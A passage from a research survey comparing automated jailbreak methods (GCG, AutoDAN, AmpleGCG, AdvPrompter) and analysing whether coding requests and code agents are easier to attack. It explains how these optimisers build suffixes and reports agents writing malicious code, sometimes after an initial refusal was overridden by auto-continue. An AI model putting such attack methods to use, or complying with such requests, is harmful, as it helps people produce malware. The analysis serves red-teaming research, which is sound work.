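An AutoDAN search took about 12 minutes per request, compared with 15 for GCG on the same hardware. The 12 minutes don't include the time people had already spent writing and testing the original jailbreak.

The paper checks its scoring on a small sample. Five people judged Llama-2's replies to 50 GCG attacks, with the majority view deciding each case. They counted 14% as successes, and searching for refusal phrases gave the same rate. But the two methods agreed on only 76% of the individual replies. With seven successes each and 12 disagreements, they had only one success in common. An overall rate can therefore look accurate even when most of the replies counted as successes are the wrong ones. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 90% of the replies but gave a higher success rate, 24%.

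### Llama-2 with a system prompt

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Llama-2 originally came with one that stressed safety, but Liu and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-2 without a system prompt. They acknowledge that the genetic algorithm performs poorly when Llama-2 has a robust system prompt, and compare the difficulty to vanishing gradients, a problem in training neural networks where the signal for improvement becomes too weak to use. If an affirmative opening is almost impossible with every prompt in the population, the scores may do little to guide the search.

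They add that AutoDAN still does well on most models, citing two benchmarks. One is *HarmBench* (2024), which compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. A later test suggests that AutoDAN's success depends heavily on which models are tested. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, gave ten open models Llama-2's safety-oriented system prompt. AutoDAN succeeded with 1% of requests on Llama-2-7B and no more than 5% on any of the six Llama models, but with 61% on Gemma2-2B and 67% on Vicuna-13B. It averaged 22% over all ten models. GCG averaged 28%, and succeeded with 36% of requests on Llama-2-7B.

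With their harder test set and stricter scoring, Liao and Sun got an intermediate result of 40% on Llama-2 for the sentences-only version of AutoDAN. The original paper's 60.8% is therefore hard to generalise, even to other tests on the same model. Guo and colleagues found that AutoDAN made one code agent refuse more often on two of their three test sets.

### Another method called AutoDAN

A second method called *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) appeared in the same month. It uses gradients and no handwritten jailbreak. The program writes a suffix from left to right, choosing each token for how much more likely it makes the affirmative opening and how naturally it continues the text. After "Los", few words other than "Angeles" read naturally, so the choice depends mostly on readability. After "in", hundreds of words would fit, so the program can pick one that makes the affirmative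 opening more likely.

On Vicuna-7B, these suffixes had a success rate of 88% on new requests, with or without a perplexity filter. GCG's rate was 96% without the filter and zero with it. Some of the suffixes were instructions to reply with fiction, in a foreign language or in Python code, though the program had no examples of these tactics. The Python suffixes matter when comparing general and coding requests, because they can turn a general request into a coding one.

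Zhu and colleagues say that the genetic methods do better on Llama-2 than their own gradient-based method, but need handwritten prompts to start from. Their method and one of the genetic methods are both called AutoDAN, so it is easy to confuse their results. Guo and colleagues used the genetic AutoDAN in their code-agent study, and Boreiko and colleagues also tested it. Paulus and colleagues compared AdvPrompter with the gradient-based one. In the rest of this section, "AutoDAN" means the genetic method unless the text says otherwise.

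### AdvPrompter: a model that learns to write suffixes

AutoDAN and GCG normally begin a new search for each request. AdvPrompter (Paulus et al.) instead trains a language model to write the suffix, starting from the version of Llama-2 without chat training. The trained model reads a request and adds a natural-sounding continuation, which often gives the request an innocent purpose or context.

The training aims to lower a loss with two parts:

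$$\mathcal{L}(x,q,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{1}{t}\log p_{\text{target}}(y_t \mid x,q,y_{<t}) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{|q|}\log p_{\text{base}}(q_t\mid x,q_{<t})$$

The first term is low when the target model is likely to produce the affirmative opening $y$ after the request $x$ and suffix $q$. The second is low when an ordinary language model assigns the suffix a high probability, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term.

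The factor $1/t$ gives the first token of the opening full weight, the second half weight, the third a third, and so on. This deals with the problem Liao and Sun found in GCG. In the earlier example with a ten-token opening, GCG ranked the suffix that made the first token unlikely higher because its total loss was lower (2.4 against 3.6). The new weights reverse the order, giving that suffix a loss of about 2.3 and the other about 1.0.

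### Training in alternating rounds

Such a model is hard to train by calculating how each of its weights affects the target's loss and adjusting the weights accordingly, because the suffix that passes between the two models is again made of discrete tokens. Paulus and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but it did not produce an effective attacker.

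AdvPrompter's training alternates between two steps. First, the program searches for better suffixes than AdvPrompter currently writes. AdvPrompter proposes several possible next tokens, and the program calculates the loss for each. It keeps several partial suffixes at a time, because the token that looks best now may not lead to the best complete suffix. In the second step, AdvPrompter trains on the suffixes the search found, favouring those that jailbroke the target. Its proposals then improve in the next round, so the search finds better suffixes for it to train on.

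At the start of training, this search found worse suffixes than the gradient-based AutoDAN. Later in training, its suffixes were as good or better, though it tested only about a fortieth as many candidates for each token.

AmpleGCG also trains a language model to write suffixes, but it uses examples from GCG searches that finish before training begins, so the model learns to imitate unreadable text. AdvPrompter helps find its own examples during training, and the loss keeps them readable.

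### Access and cost

Training AdvPrompter requires the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients. Paulus and colleagues call this "graybox" access because it reveals more than a text-only service but less than white-box access. They conclude that gradients are not essential for finding readable suffixes, partly because requiring a suffix to make sense already rules out most tokens. Once trained, AdvPrompter writes suffixes without any information from the target.

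AdvPrompter does most of its computation during training rather than during each attack. Training took about 16 hours on two graphics processors for target models with 7 billion parameters, and about 20 hours for those with 13 billion. The trained model writes a suffix in one or two seconds, while GCG and the gradient-based AutoDAN needed 20 minutes or more for each request. Sixteen hours is about as long as 50 such searches, so training saves time over thousands of requests but not over a handful. Repeated attempts at the same request also add very little time.

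### What the AdvPrompter paper found

Paulus and colleagues used 60% of AdvBench for training and kept 104 requests for the final test. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrases, and reported how often a single suffix worked and how often at least one of ten did. The table gives these success rates, in per cent, for AdvPrompter and universal GCG suffixes.

| Target model | AdvPrompter, one attempt | AdvPrompter, ten attempts | GCG, one attempt | GCG, ten attempts |
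|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33.4 | 87.5 | 36.7 | 82.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3 | 96.1 | 46.2 | 99.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.0 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The number of attempts matters more here than the choice of method. On Vicuna, a single AdvPrompter suffix failed two times out of three. Even without AdvPrompter's training, the original Llama-2 model succeeded more often when it had more tries at writing a suffix.

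Llama-2 was again the hardest target. A version of AdvPrompter with extra initial training reached 46.1% in ten attempts and 12.5% in one. The 1% for a single universal GCG suffix is far below the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for the same model, so the Llama-2 figures depend on how each team ran its test.

The comparison also lacks a no-attack baseline, which matters most for the weakest target, Pythia-12B. AdvPrompter's success rate on this model was 80.3% with one attempt. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues found that Pythia-12B complied with 84% of 25 AdvBench requests that had no suffix. The tests differ, but a suffix probably contributes little when a model refuses so rarely.

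The transfer tests trained AdvPrompter on Vicuna-13B and tried its suffixes on other models. On GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a single AdvPrompter attempt did better than ten attempts with either GCG or the gradient-based AutoDAN. This may be partly because AdvPrompter writes a new suffix for each request, while the other methods used the same universal suffix for all of them.

### When a readable suffix changes the request

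Readable text can change what a request means. In one example from the AdvPrompter paper, the request was for advice on bullying people online, but the suffix turned it into a request for examples of bullying that people should be aware of. The target responded with harmless advice, which counted as a success because it contained no refusal phrase. The opposite error occurred when a target was asked to develop an app that would collect personal data without consent. It apologised for being unable to develop apps and then explained how to make one, but the response counted as a failure because of the apology.

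Paulus and colleagues therefore rescored some of the results with StrongREJECT, in which GPT-4 rates each reply from 0 to 1 for how specific and harmful it is. AdvPrompter's result on Vicuna fell from 87.5% to 72.8% with ten attempts, and from 33.4% to 22.7% with one.

The paper's claim that the stricter scoring left the order of the methods unchanged is true for ten attempts, but not for one attempt on Mistral, where GCG moved from last place (46.2%) to first (41.4%). AdvPrompter fell from 54.3% to 35.1%, and the gradient-based AutoDAN from 51.9% to 23.4%. Both readable methods lost much more than GCG, possibly because their suffixes more often changed the subject or softened the request. A code agent given such an altered request might carry it out and still not do what the attacker wanted.

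### Training models to resist

Developers can also use quickly generated suffixes to train models to resist attacks. Paulus and colleagues used AdvPrompter to generate 2,000 adversarial prompts for each of two models, paired the prompts with refusals and trained the models on these pairs. With six attempts per request, the attack success rate fell from 81.8% to 3.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 93.3% to 1.9% on Mistral-7B. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points.

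These low rates apply to the version of AdvPrompter that produced the training data. After further training against the hardened models, AdvPrompter recovered some of its success, but its attacks were still about a third as effective as on the original models. The researchers suggested that developers could alternate between training the attacker and the target. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a large-scale version of such training and reports that the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones.

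### How the four methods differ

The table compares the four methods as their original papers describe them. "Access" refers to the model on which the optimisation takes place. With all four, researchers can send the finished text to other models without special access.

| Method | Access needed | Form of output | Where the computing cost falls | What the method optimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights, to compute gradients | Unreadable suffix | A new search for each suffix, though many requests can share one | The tokens of the suffix, to make an affirmative opening more likely |
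| AmpleGCG | Weights while collecting training data, none afterwards | Many unreadable suffixes for each request | GCG searches and training at the start, then seconds per request | A generator's weights, to imitate suffixes that worked |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | Output probabilities, but no gradients | Readable passage derived from a handwritten jailbreak | A new search for each request | The sentences and words of the passage, to make an affirmative opening more likely |
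| AdvPrompter | Output probabilities during training, none afterwards | Readable suffix written for each request | Training at the start, then seconds per request | A generator's weights, to make an affirmative opening more likely while keeping the suffix readable |

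## The case that coding requests are easier to attack

Tan and colleagues, whose study appeared in September 2025, found coding requests easier to attack than general ones at every model size they tested.

Young and Moody (2026) argue in *Code as a Weapon* that coding models should refuse more reliably than chatbots because their output can be ready to run. They also argue that existing tests cannot show whether coding models do so. If Young and Moody are right, tests on general requests make coding models look safer than they are.

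### The same attack on two sets of requests

The three models were Qwen2.5-0.5B from Alibaba, Llama-3.2-1B from Meta and GPT-OSS-20B. To compare with AdvBench, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o one example and asked it to write 100 prompts for harmful scripts. They ran the attack on each request ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

Each reply received a keyword score based on refusal phrases, and GPT-4o judged whether it would help someone do harm. The table gives both success rates in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

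| Model | Requests | Keyword score | GPT-4o's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General | 93.3 (2.1) | 62.6 (3.5) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7 (2.4) | 66.1 (4.4) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | General | 68.7 (5.1) | 39.9 (3.2) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6 (3.5) | 63.4 (3.9) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General | none | 4.0 (2.0) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Coding | none | 12.3 (4.2) |

GPT-OSS-20B has no keyword score because it writes out its reasoning first, and that text rarely contains the usual refusal phrases.

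Tan and colleagues used the same models, search method and judge for both sets of requests, which avoids the wide variation in results between teams. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published GCG success rates for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench that range from 23.7% to 88%, a spread that could easily hide a difference between coding and general requests.

According to GPT-4o, coding requests succeeded more often than general ones on all three models. The largest gap was 23.5 percentage points, on Llama-3.2-1B. Two variants of GCG scored 37.8% and 31.8% on this model with AdvBench, so changing the search made less difference than changing the requests. The success rate tripled with coding requests on GPT-OSS-20B, by far the hardest of the three to attack, so the effect does not seem limited to very small models.

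The two scores for Llama-3.2-1B suggest that its increase on coding requests came both from fewer refusals and from a larger share of harmful replies among the rest. GPT-4o's figure was 58% of the keyword figure on general requests and 79% on coding requests. If the proportion had stayed at 58%, GPT-4o's figure for coding would have been about 47% instead of 63.4%. This calculation is rough because the keyword list can miss refusals.

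One possible reason is the reply opening that GCG optimises for. In the coding set, this opening is a sentence such as "Sure, here is a script", and a model trained on a lot of code will probably continue with a script. Earlier studies found that replies to general requests often stop short or change the subject after an agreeable opening. Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Why harm may be harder to recognise in code

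Tan and colleagues suggest that a model often relies on its own assessment of whether a reply is harmful, and that this assessment is less reliable for code. In their examples from GPT-OSS-20B, the reply to a general request about breaking into a network states its criminal purpose in the first sentence. The reply to a request for a script that deletes a server's audit logs (records of who did what) starts with code that connects to the server and logs in. Apart from the function's name, these lines could come from any administrator's script.

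The same difficulty affects requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone trying to fix a program or someone trying to break into it. OpenAI responded with a pilot scheme that gives defenders priority access to its most capable models. The scheme makes sense if the wording of a request is often not enough to decide whether to help.

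Because of this ambiguity, refusing more often also means refusing more legitimate requests. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but also refused more requests that it should have accepted. *Claude Code*, a web page of Anthropic's test results, shows a similar pattern for two other configurations. Claude Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of malicious requests and completed 92.75% of the harmless or dual-use tasks. Sonnet 4.6, with an extra reminder in its instructions, refused 80.94% of the malicious requests and completed 97.47% of the other tasks. A developer that wants its coding model to remain useful may therefore let it accept some harmful requests that a stricter model would refuse.

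The RMCBench results also fit this explanation, since models refused about half as often when a request described malicious code without openly malicious words.

However, the explanation does not fit all of Tan and colleagues' results. Most of the coding requests they print are explicit, and some name ransomware, backdoors or viruses. A model does not have to infer the intent behind a request for ransomware, so the difficulty would have to arise later, when the model assesses the code it is writing.

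Tan and colleagues also present the result as evidence that attackers can exploit a model's reasoning. Of the three models, only GPT-OSS-20B reasons at length before it answers. The largest increase was on Llama-3.2-1B, which has no separate reasoning stage, so at least that increase must have another cause.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

The result for Qwen2.5-0.5B is weak evidence. The two GPT-4o scores differ by 3.5 points, no more than the standard deviation of either, and the keyword score is slightly lower for coding. The case depends mainly on the other two models.

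If the standard deviations measure the spread between the ten runs, they also leave out variation from the choice of requests. The coding result for GPT-OSS-20B is about 12 successes per 100 requests, and a different 100 requests of the same kind could plausibly give 9 or 16. The gap on Llama-3.2-1B is too large to be explained by the choice of requests.

A more serious problem is that Tan and colleagues did not match the two sets for severity. AdvBench includes threats and dangerous advice, while the coding set includes requests such as disabling a firewall without permission. Models may refuse some of the general requests more firmly because the harm is greater, whether or not code is involved. GPT-4o's severity ratings of the replies were generally high for both sets in the ten attacks on GPT-OSS-20B that the paper illustrates. This suggests that the successful coding attacks were not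 trivial, but it does not show that the requests were equally severe.

The sets also differ in age. AdvBench had been public for two years, so developers may have trained their models to refuse its requests or similar ones, while GPT-4o wrote the coding requests for this study. Some of the gap could therefore reflect how familiar the models were with each kind of request. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 sets of malicious coding requests and concludes that refusal rates from different sets are not directly comparable, because the sets differ in content, format and scoring. Tan and colleagues used the same judge for both sets, which removes only the difference in scoring.

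Another flaw is that AdvBench itself includes coding requests, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) had five language models classify AdvBench's 520 harmful behaviours as requests for working software or for information. By majority vote, 130 were for software and 390 for information. The distinction seems fairly stable. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody replaced four of the five judges, and the new panel gave the same label as the first to 94.45% of 3,133 requests from AdvBench and three other sets.

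If a quarter of the general requests were really coding requests, the comparison partly measures coding against coding. Suppose that GCG succeeded on this quarter as often as it did on the coding set. For Llama-3.2-1B, the success rate on the remaining three quarters would then be

$$\frac{39.9 - 0.25 \times 63.4}{0.75} \approx 32.1$$

and the gap would grow from 23.5 points to about 31. On GPT-OSS-20B, the same calculation lowers the general figure from 4.0% to about 1.2%, a tenth of the coding figure. The assumption may be wrong, but it is easy to test. Reporting GCG's results separately for the two parts of AdvBench would compare coding and general requests from the same source and of the same age.

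### How much GCG added

"Easier to attack" could mean that coding requests succeed more often than general requests with GCG, or that GCG raises their success rate more. Tan and colleagues' table supports only the first claim. The second requires a no-attack baseline for each model and request set.

Suppose, for example, that a model complies with 5% of general requests and 30% of coding requests without a suffix, and that GCG raises both rates by 30 points. The final rates would be 35% and 60%, which is close to the pattern on Llama-3.2-1B. But GCG would have worked equally well on both sets, since the 25-point gap existed before the attack.

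The paper gives a success rate without a suffix only alongside its ten illustrated attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, where it was about zero. If that holds for both full sets of requests, GCG raised the success rate on this model by about 12 percentage points for coding requests and 4 for general ones. This is the best evidence that the optimiser itself works better on code, but it comes from the model on which GCG rarely succeeded.

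The other two models plausibly have a substantial baseline. In their review, Young and Moody describe an unpublished test in which they gave 13 coding models harmful requests without an optimiser. The models refused nearly all requests for harmful information but complied much more often with matching requests for code. The difference in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. This supports the view that refusal training works less well on coding requests, and it also means that a gap like the one on Llama-3.2-1B could exist without GCG.

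Attacks can still add to such a baseline. According to Young and Moody, rewording the requests in MalwareBench, another set of malicious coding requests, as jailbreaks lowered the average rejection rate from roughly 61% to 40%. The share of requests that the models did not reject therefore rose from about 39% to 60%, which means the rate for plain requests was already nearly two thirds of the rate with jailbreaks.

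*Sockpuppetting* reports a more extreme case, in which GCG attacks on Gemma and Llama-3.1 did little better than the requests alone. The paper gives several possible reasons, including a rule that stopped some searches early and better safety training in newer models.

### Code agents that comply without an optimiser

Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, measured how often code agents comply when the attacker uses no optimiser. Their benchmark, JAWS-Bench, has three parts. In the first, the agent starts with an empty workspace and receives one of the 182 requests from Levels 1 and 2 of RMCBench. In the other two, the workspace already contains an unfinished malicious program, either a single file or a project with several files, which the agent is asked to complete.

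A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first decides whether the agent complied and whether the result is harmful. If the result is harmful, software checks the code for syntax errors, and another agent tries to run it in a sandbox. Each percentage in the table is a share of all requests, and each column counts only cases that passed the previous checks.

| Starting workspace | Requests | Agent complied | Result was harmful | No syntax errors | Ran without errors |
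|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 182 | 60.5 | 57.8 | 52.3 | 27.2 |
| One unfinished file | 100 | 77.7 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 4.3 |
| Unfinished project | 180 | 84.0 | 74.1 | 59.9 | 31.3 |

The first row averages seven models and the other two average six. For those six models, compliance in the empty workspace was about 56%.

The agents in these tests ran on OpenHands, an open-source framework, but the choice of framework does not seem to affect the results much. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, agents produced harmful code for 32.0% of requests in the empty workspace on OpenHands and 31.3% on SWE-Agent, another framework.

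The rise in compliance from the first row to the others somewhat supports the argument about intent. GPT-4.1 complied with 33% of requests in the empty workspace, 98% with an unfinished file and 97% with an unfinished project. Saha and colleagues think the existing code makes the request look like ordinary programming work. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the rise may not be due to the existing code alone.

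A further experiment suggests that models can detect more of this harm than they usually act on. Saha and colleagues told agents to check the request and the workspace for possible harm before starting work on an unfinished project. Compliance fell by 19 to 43 points for four of the five models tested but hardly changed for Qwen3-235B. The instruction may also have made the agents more cautious in general.

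Tan and colleagues did not run any code, so the last column of the table matters for their figures. In the empty workspace, only about 47% of the harmful programs ran without errors. If the same were true of the successful coding attacks on Llama-3.2-1B, the coding success rate would fall from 63.4% to about 30%, below the 39.9% for general requests. That comparison would be harsh, because general answers can also be useless and nobody tested those as strictly, and a program with an error may need only a small repair. Even so, such a large adjustment shows that the claim depends heavily on what counts as success.

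Saha and colleagues also gave the 80 Level 1 requests to the same seven models with and without an agent. The average success rate was 31.4% for the plain models and 44.8% for the agents. The paper reports a 1.6-fold increase, which is the average of the seven models' separate ratios, while the ratio of the two averages is 1.4. Six of the seven models produced harmful code more often as agents, which matches the earlier *RedCode* finding that agents refuse less.

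The agents' logs contain a possible reason. A model sometimes refused at first, but the agent software automatically told it to continue, and it went on to plan and write the program. In a chat, the first refusal would normally have ended the exchange. GPT-4.1 was the exception, and its rate fell from 34.1% to 15.0%. It still complied in about 35% of cases as an agent, but it often asked for clarification, which nobody could give in a fully automated test.

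JAWS-Bench contains no general requests, so it cannot show whether coding requests are easier to attack. It does provide a baseline for agents, which is high for many of them. In the empty workspace, DeepSeek-R1 produced harmful code for 78% of requests with no jailbreak text, so an optimiser could raise that figure by at most 22 points. OpenAI's o1 produced harmful code for only 22.6% of the same requests, which leaves far more room for an increase.

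## The case that optimisers often fail to help against code agents

When a code agent already carries out most harmful requests, an optimiser can't raise the success rate much, and the text it adds can lower it. Guo and colleagues found both effects when they ran GCG, AmpleGCG, AdvPrompter and AutoDAN against two code agents, in a study dated October 2025 and published at ICLR 2026. In 16 of 24 comparisons, the optimised requests succeeded less often than the same requests in plain form.

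### Results on two agents

The first agent, OpenCodeInterpreter, runs on a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for programming. Its software also blocks certain commands regardless of the model's output, so some of its resistance does not come from refusal training. The second, ReAct, is a general design in which a language model reasons about a task before each action.

The team sent both agents the 1,152 requests in RedCode-Exec, RedCode-Gen and RMCBench, first without jailbreak text and then in the version each optimiser produced. The 182 RMCBench requests contain no jailbreak templates, so the no-attack rate is a true baseline there too. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with the plain refusal rate for comparison. Results above the no-attack baseline are in bold.

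| Agent | Test set | Refused, no attack | Success, no attack | GCG | AmpleGCG | AdvPrompter | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | RedCode-Exec | 14.70 | 55.46 | 54.69 | 41.11 | 46.42 | 29.26 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | RedCode-Gen | 90.00 | 9.38 | **35.62** | **19.38** | **28.75** | 1.88 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | RMCBench | 81.32 | 18.68 | **43.96** | 16.48 | **24.18** | **32.42** |
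| ReAct | RedCode-Exec | 11.36 | 56.67 | **57.53** | **59.75** | 51.60 | 50.99 |
| ReAct | RedCode-Gen | 34.38 | 65.62 | 59.38 | 35.00 | 56.88 | 30.00 |
| ReAct | RMCBench | 33.52 | 66.48 | 64.84 | 54.40 | 65.93 | 63.74 |

Six of the eight improvements were against OpenCodeInterpreter on RedCode-Gen and RMCBench, where it refused 81% to 90% of the plain requests. GCG raised the number of successes from 15 to 57 out of 160 on RedCode-Gen and from 34 to 80 out of 182 on RMCBench. ReAct refused only about a third of the same requests, and no optimiser helped against it on either set.

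The other two improvements, both with ReAct on RedCode-Exec, are small. GCG added seven successes in 810 requests and AmpleGCG added 25. ReAct also refused slightly more often with each optimiser, so the net gain must have come from requests it had previously tried and failed to complete.

Some of the losses are just as small. On RMCBench, AdvPrompter's result with ReAct is one request below the baseline. Others are too large to be chance. AutoDAN cut OpenCodeInterpreter's rate on RedCode-Exec by 26 percentage points, and AutoDAN and AmpleGCG each about halved ReAct's rate on RedCode-Gen.

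A suffix may change which requests succeed even when the average success rate stays close to the baseline. GCG's average on RedCode-Exec with OpenCodeInterpreter is almost the same as the rate for plain requests, but a breakdown in the paper's appendix shows that GCG succeeded on about 59 requests that had failed in plain form and failed on about 63 that had succeeded. Some of these changes could be due to chance variation between runs. GCG also took about 71 seconds per request, compared with 36 for a plain one.

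### Why baseline refusal matters so much

An optimiser can help by turning refusals into successes, but it can also spoil requests that would have succeeded anyway. Let $r$ be the share of plain requests that the agent refuses and $s$ the share that succeed. If the optimiser turns a fraction $a$ of the refusals into successes and spoils a fraction $b$ of the successes, the attack success rate changes by

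$$\Delta = r\,a - s\,b$$

The formula is exact for RMCBench, where every reply counts as either a refusal or a success. The optimiser leaves the success rate unchanged when $a/b = s/r$. With OpenCodeInterpreter, $s/r$ is 18.68/81.32, or about 0.23, so an optimiser raises the success rate even if it spoils successes four times as readily as it overcomes refusals. With ReAct, $s/r$ is about 2, so the optimiser has to overcome refusals about twice as readily as it spoils successes just to keep the success rate the same.

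The same optimiser can therefore help against one agent and hurt against the other, even if it converts refusals and spoils successes at the same rates on both. If GCG turned 36% of refusals into successes and spoiled 21% of successes, it would gain about 25 points on OpenCodeInterpreter and lose about 2 on ReAct, which is very close to what Guo and colleagues observed. These percentages come from fitting the formula to those results, so the match does not prove that GCG behaved this way. But fitting the RedCode-Gen results gives similar values, 32% and 26%, which makes the explanation more plausible.

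An optimiser has room to raise the attack success rate when a model refuses most plain requests, but it may not do so. OpenCodeInterpreter refused 90% of the plain RedCode-Gen requests, and AutoDAN raised the refusal rate to 97.5%. Tan and colleagues found that GCG rarely succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, where nearly every plain request also seems to have failed.

Comparisons with other models suggest that ReAct is the more typical of the two agents, and so that the optimisers did well in the less common setting. The refusal rates that Chen and colleagues report for 11 models average about 43% on these 182 RMCBench requests, weighted by the number of requests. ReAct's rate of 34% is much closer to this than OpenCodeInterpreter's 81%. The seven newer models that Saha and colleagues tested as agents complied with 60.5% of the same requests on average, which also resembles ReAct. These comparisons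 are rough because the scoring rules differ.

OpenCodeInterpreter's underlying model does not fully explain its high refusal rate either. Its developers built it on DeepSeek-Coder, an open model for programming. In the original RedCode study, Guo and colleagues found that an agent based on DeepSeek-Coder refused only 1.3% of the RedCode-Gen requests, compared with OpenCodeInterpreter's 90%. The model version and the judge may have differed, but a gap this wide suggests that fine-tuning and the surrounding agent software can greatly change how many refusals there are for an optimiser to overcome.

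Young and Moody give another reason to be cautious when comparing results between test sets. None of the 13 collections of malicious coding requests they reviewed, including RedCode and RMCBench, reports a standard measure of how well raters agreed on what counts as a refusal. Comparisons within each row of the table are safer because the requests and the scoring rule stay the same.

### Commercial assistants, other languages and a further test

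Guo and colleagues also sent the 810 RedCode-Exec requests to two commercial coding assistants, Cursor and Codeium. Without jailbreak text, 62.60% of the requests succeeded on Cursor and 60.98% on Codeium, more than on either of the main agents. The researchers suggest that commercial assistants may put helping the user ahead of security. They did not report results for the four optimisers on these products, so the figures only show how often requests succeed without one.

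Low refusal rates limit what an optimiser could achieve by overcoming refusals. Cursor refused 7.03% of the requests and Codeium 5.93%. If an optimiser removed every refusal, and all those requests then succeeded, the success rate would rise by only about seven percentage points on Cursor and six on Codeium. A larger gain would have to come from making the agent's code work more often, which none of the four methods is designed to do.

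RedCode-Exec mostly leads agents to write Python, so the team also wrote C, C++ and Java versions of 180 requests about sensitive files and directories, and ran AmpleGCG and AutoDAN on those versions.

| Language | No attack | AmpleGCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 73.33 | 72.78 | 73.33 |
| C | 73.33 | 78.89 | 16.67 |
| C++ | 69.44 | 68.89 | 35.56 |
| Java | 74.44 | 74.45 | 63.89 |

AmpleGCG raised the success rate by about six points in C and made almost no difference elsewhere. AutoDAN had no effect on the success rate in Python but cut it by more than three quarters in C. The harmful actions were the same in all four languages, so we can't predict whether AutoDAN's text will interfere from the requested action alone.

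The team also wrote 30 requests involving SQL injection, a common flaw in which a program treats a user's input as part of a database command. The agent had to write a login script, and an attack succeeded if the script let in an unauthorised user. No optimiser beat the plain requests on either agent. OpenCodeInterpreter wrote 15 vulnerable scripts without an optimiser, nine with GCG, seven with AdvPrompter and one each with AmpleGCG and AutoDAN. ReAct wrote six without an optimiser and between one and five with each optimiser. With only 30 requests, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the fall from 15 to one is unlikely to be.

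### What retries add

A single failure may be bad luck, so the team gave each optimiser up to three tries per request on RedCode-Exec with OpenCodeInterpreter. The success rates rose for all four methods:

| Method | One try | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54.69 | 59.14 |
| AdvPrompter | 46.42 | 58.15 |
| AmpleGCG | 41.11 | 47.16 |
| AutoDAN | 29.26 | 39.26 |

GCG now exceeds the no-attack rate of 55.46% by 3.7 points, and AdvPrompter exceeds it by 2.7. But that rate comes from trying each plain request only once. An agent may fail to write working code the first time and succeed the second, so repeating the plain requests would probably have raised their rate too. Without that comparison, the small advantage cannot be credited to the optimisers.

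The results for AmpleGCG and AutoDAN are easier to interpret because both did worse with three tries than a plain request sent once. However, three tries is few for AmpleGCG, whose original tests used up to 200 suffixes per request.

### Avoiding refusal and producing working code

Guo and colleagues explain the results by noting that a code agent must also produce a program that works, which the four optimisers do nothing to ensure. They repeat this explanation in a November 2025 post for Microsoft Research, where they call it likely rather than proven.

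Some of their own results fit this well, with agents refusing less often but attacks also succeeding less often. On the SQL injection test, GCG reduced OpenCodeInterpreter's refusals from two to none, but successful attacks fell from 15 to nine. AutoDAN reduced ReAct's refusals from eight to two, but successful attacks fell from six to one. A separate experiment used prompt injection, which here placed the harmful request after an unrelated programming question. It lowered OpenCodeInterpreter's refusal rate on RedCode-Exec from 18.52% to 13.46%, but the attack success rate also fell, from 54.44% to 53.25%.

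Research on chat models offers independent support. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, on topics such as biology and mathematics, because answers to harmful questions are hard to check. They applied eight jailbreaks and marked the replies. All the jailbreaks got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%, a loss they call the jailbreak tax. If attack text can make a model worse at mathematics, it could plausibly make an agent worse at programming.

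More recent results suggest that how much a jailbreak reduces a model's performance depends on the jailbreak and the task. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions. GCG barely reduced even the weakest model's performance. In a preliminary test on a longer task, in which the model worked as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. That test used a version of Claude Opus 4.6 built to comply with all requests, so the loss came from the attack text and not from refusals. However, the task was in biology, and some of the jailbreaks disguised the request in a cipher, which a GCG suffix does not do. The result makes it plausible that added text harms agents more than chatbots, but it does not show that GCG has this effect on programming.

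### When the attack text provokes the refusal

The paper's explanation applies to only part of its table, because only RedCode-Exec required agents to run working code. Ten of the 16 results below the baseline come from the other two sets, and on RMCBench a lower success rate can only mean more refusals.

ReAct is the clearest example. All four optimisers are designed to prevent refusals, but they raised its refusal rate on all three test sets. On RedCode-Gen, AmpleGCG raised the rate from 34.38% to 65.00%, and AutoDAN raised it to 68.75%.

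In the paper's one example of this, AutoDAN wrapped a request for a harmful script in a fictional frame and asked for a piece of writing. OpenCodeInterpreter replied that the request was outside its expertise and that it could help only with computer science. This was scored as a refusal, although the agent didn't mention harm. A fictional frame suits a general chatbot, which will write about almost anything, but it can make a coding request look irrelevant to an agent built for programming.

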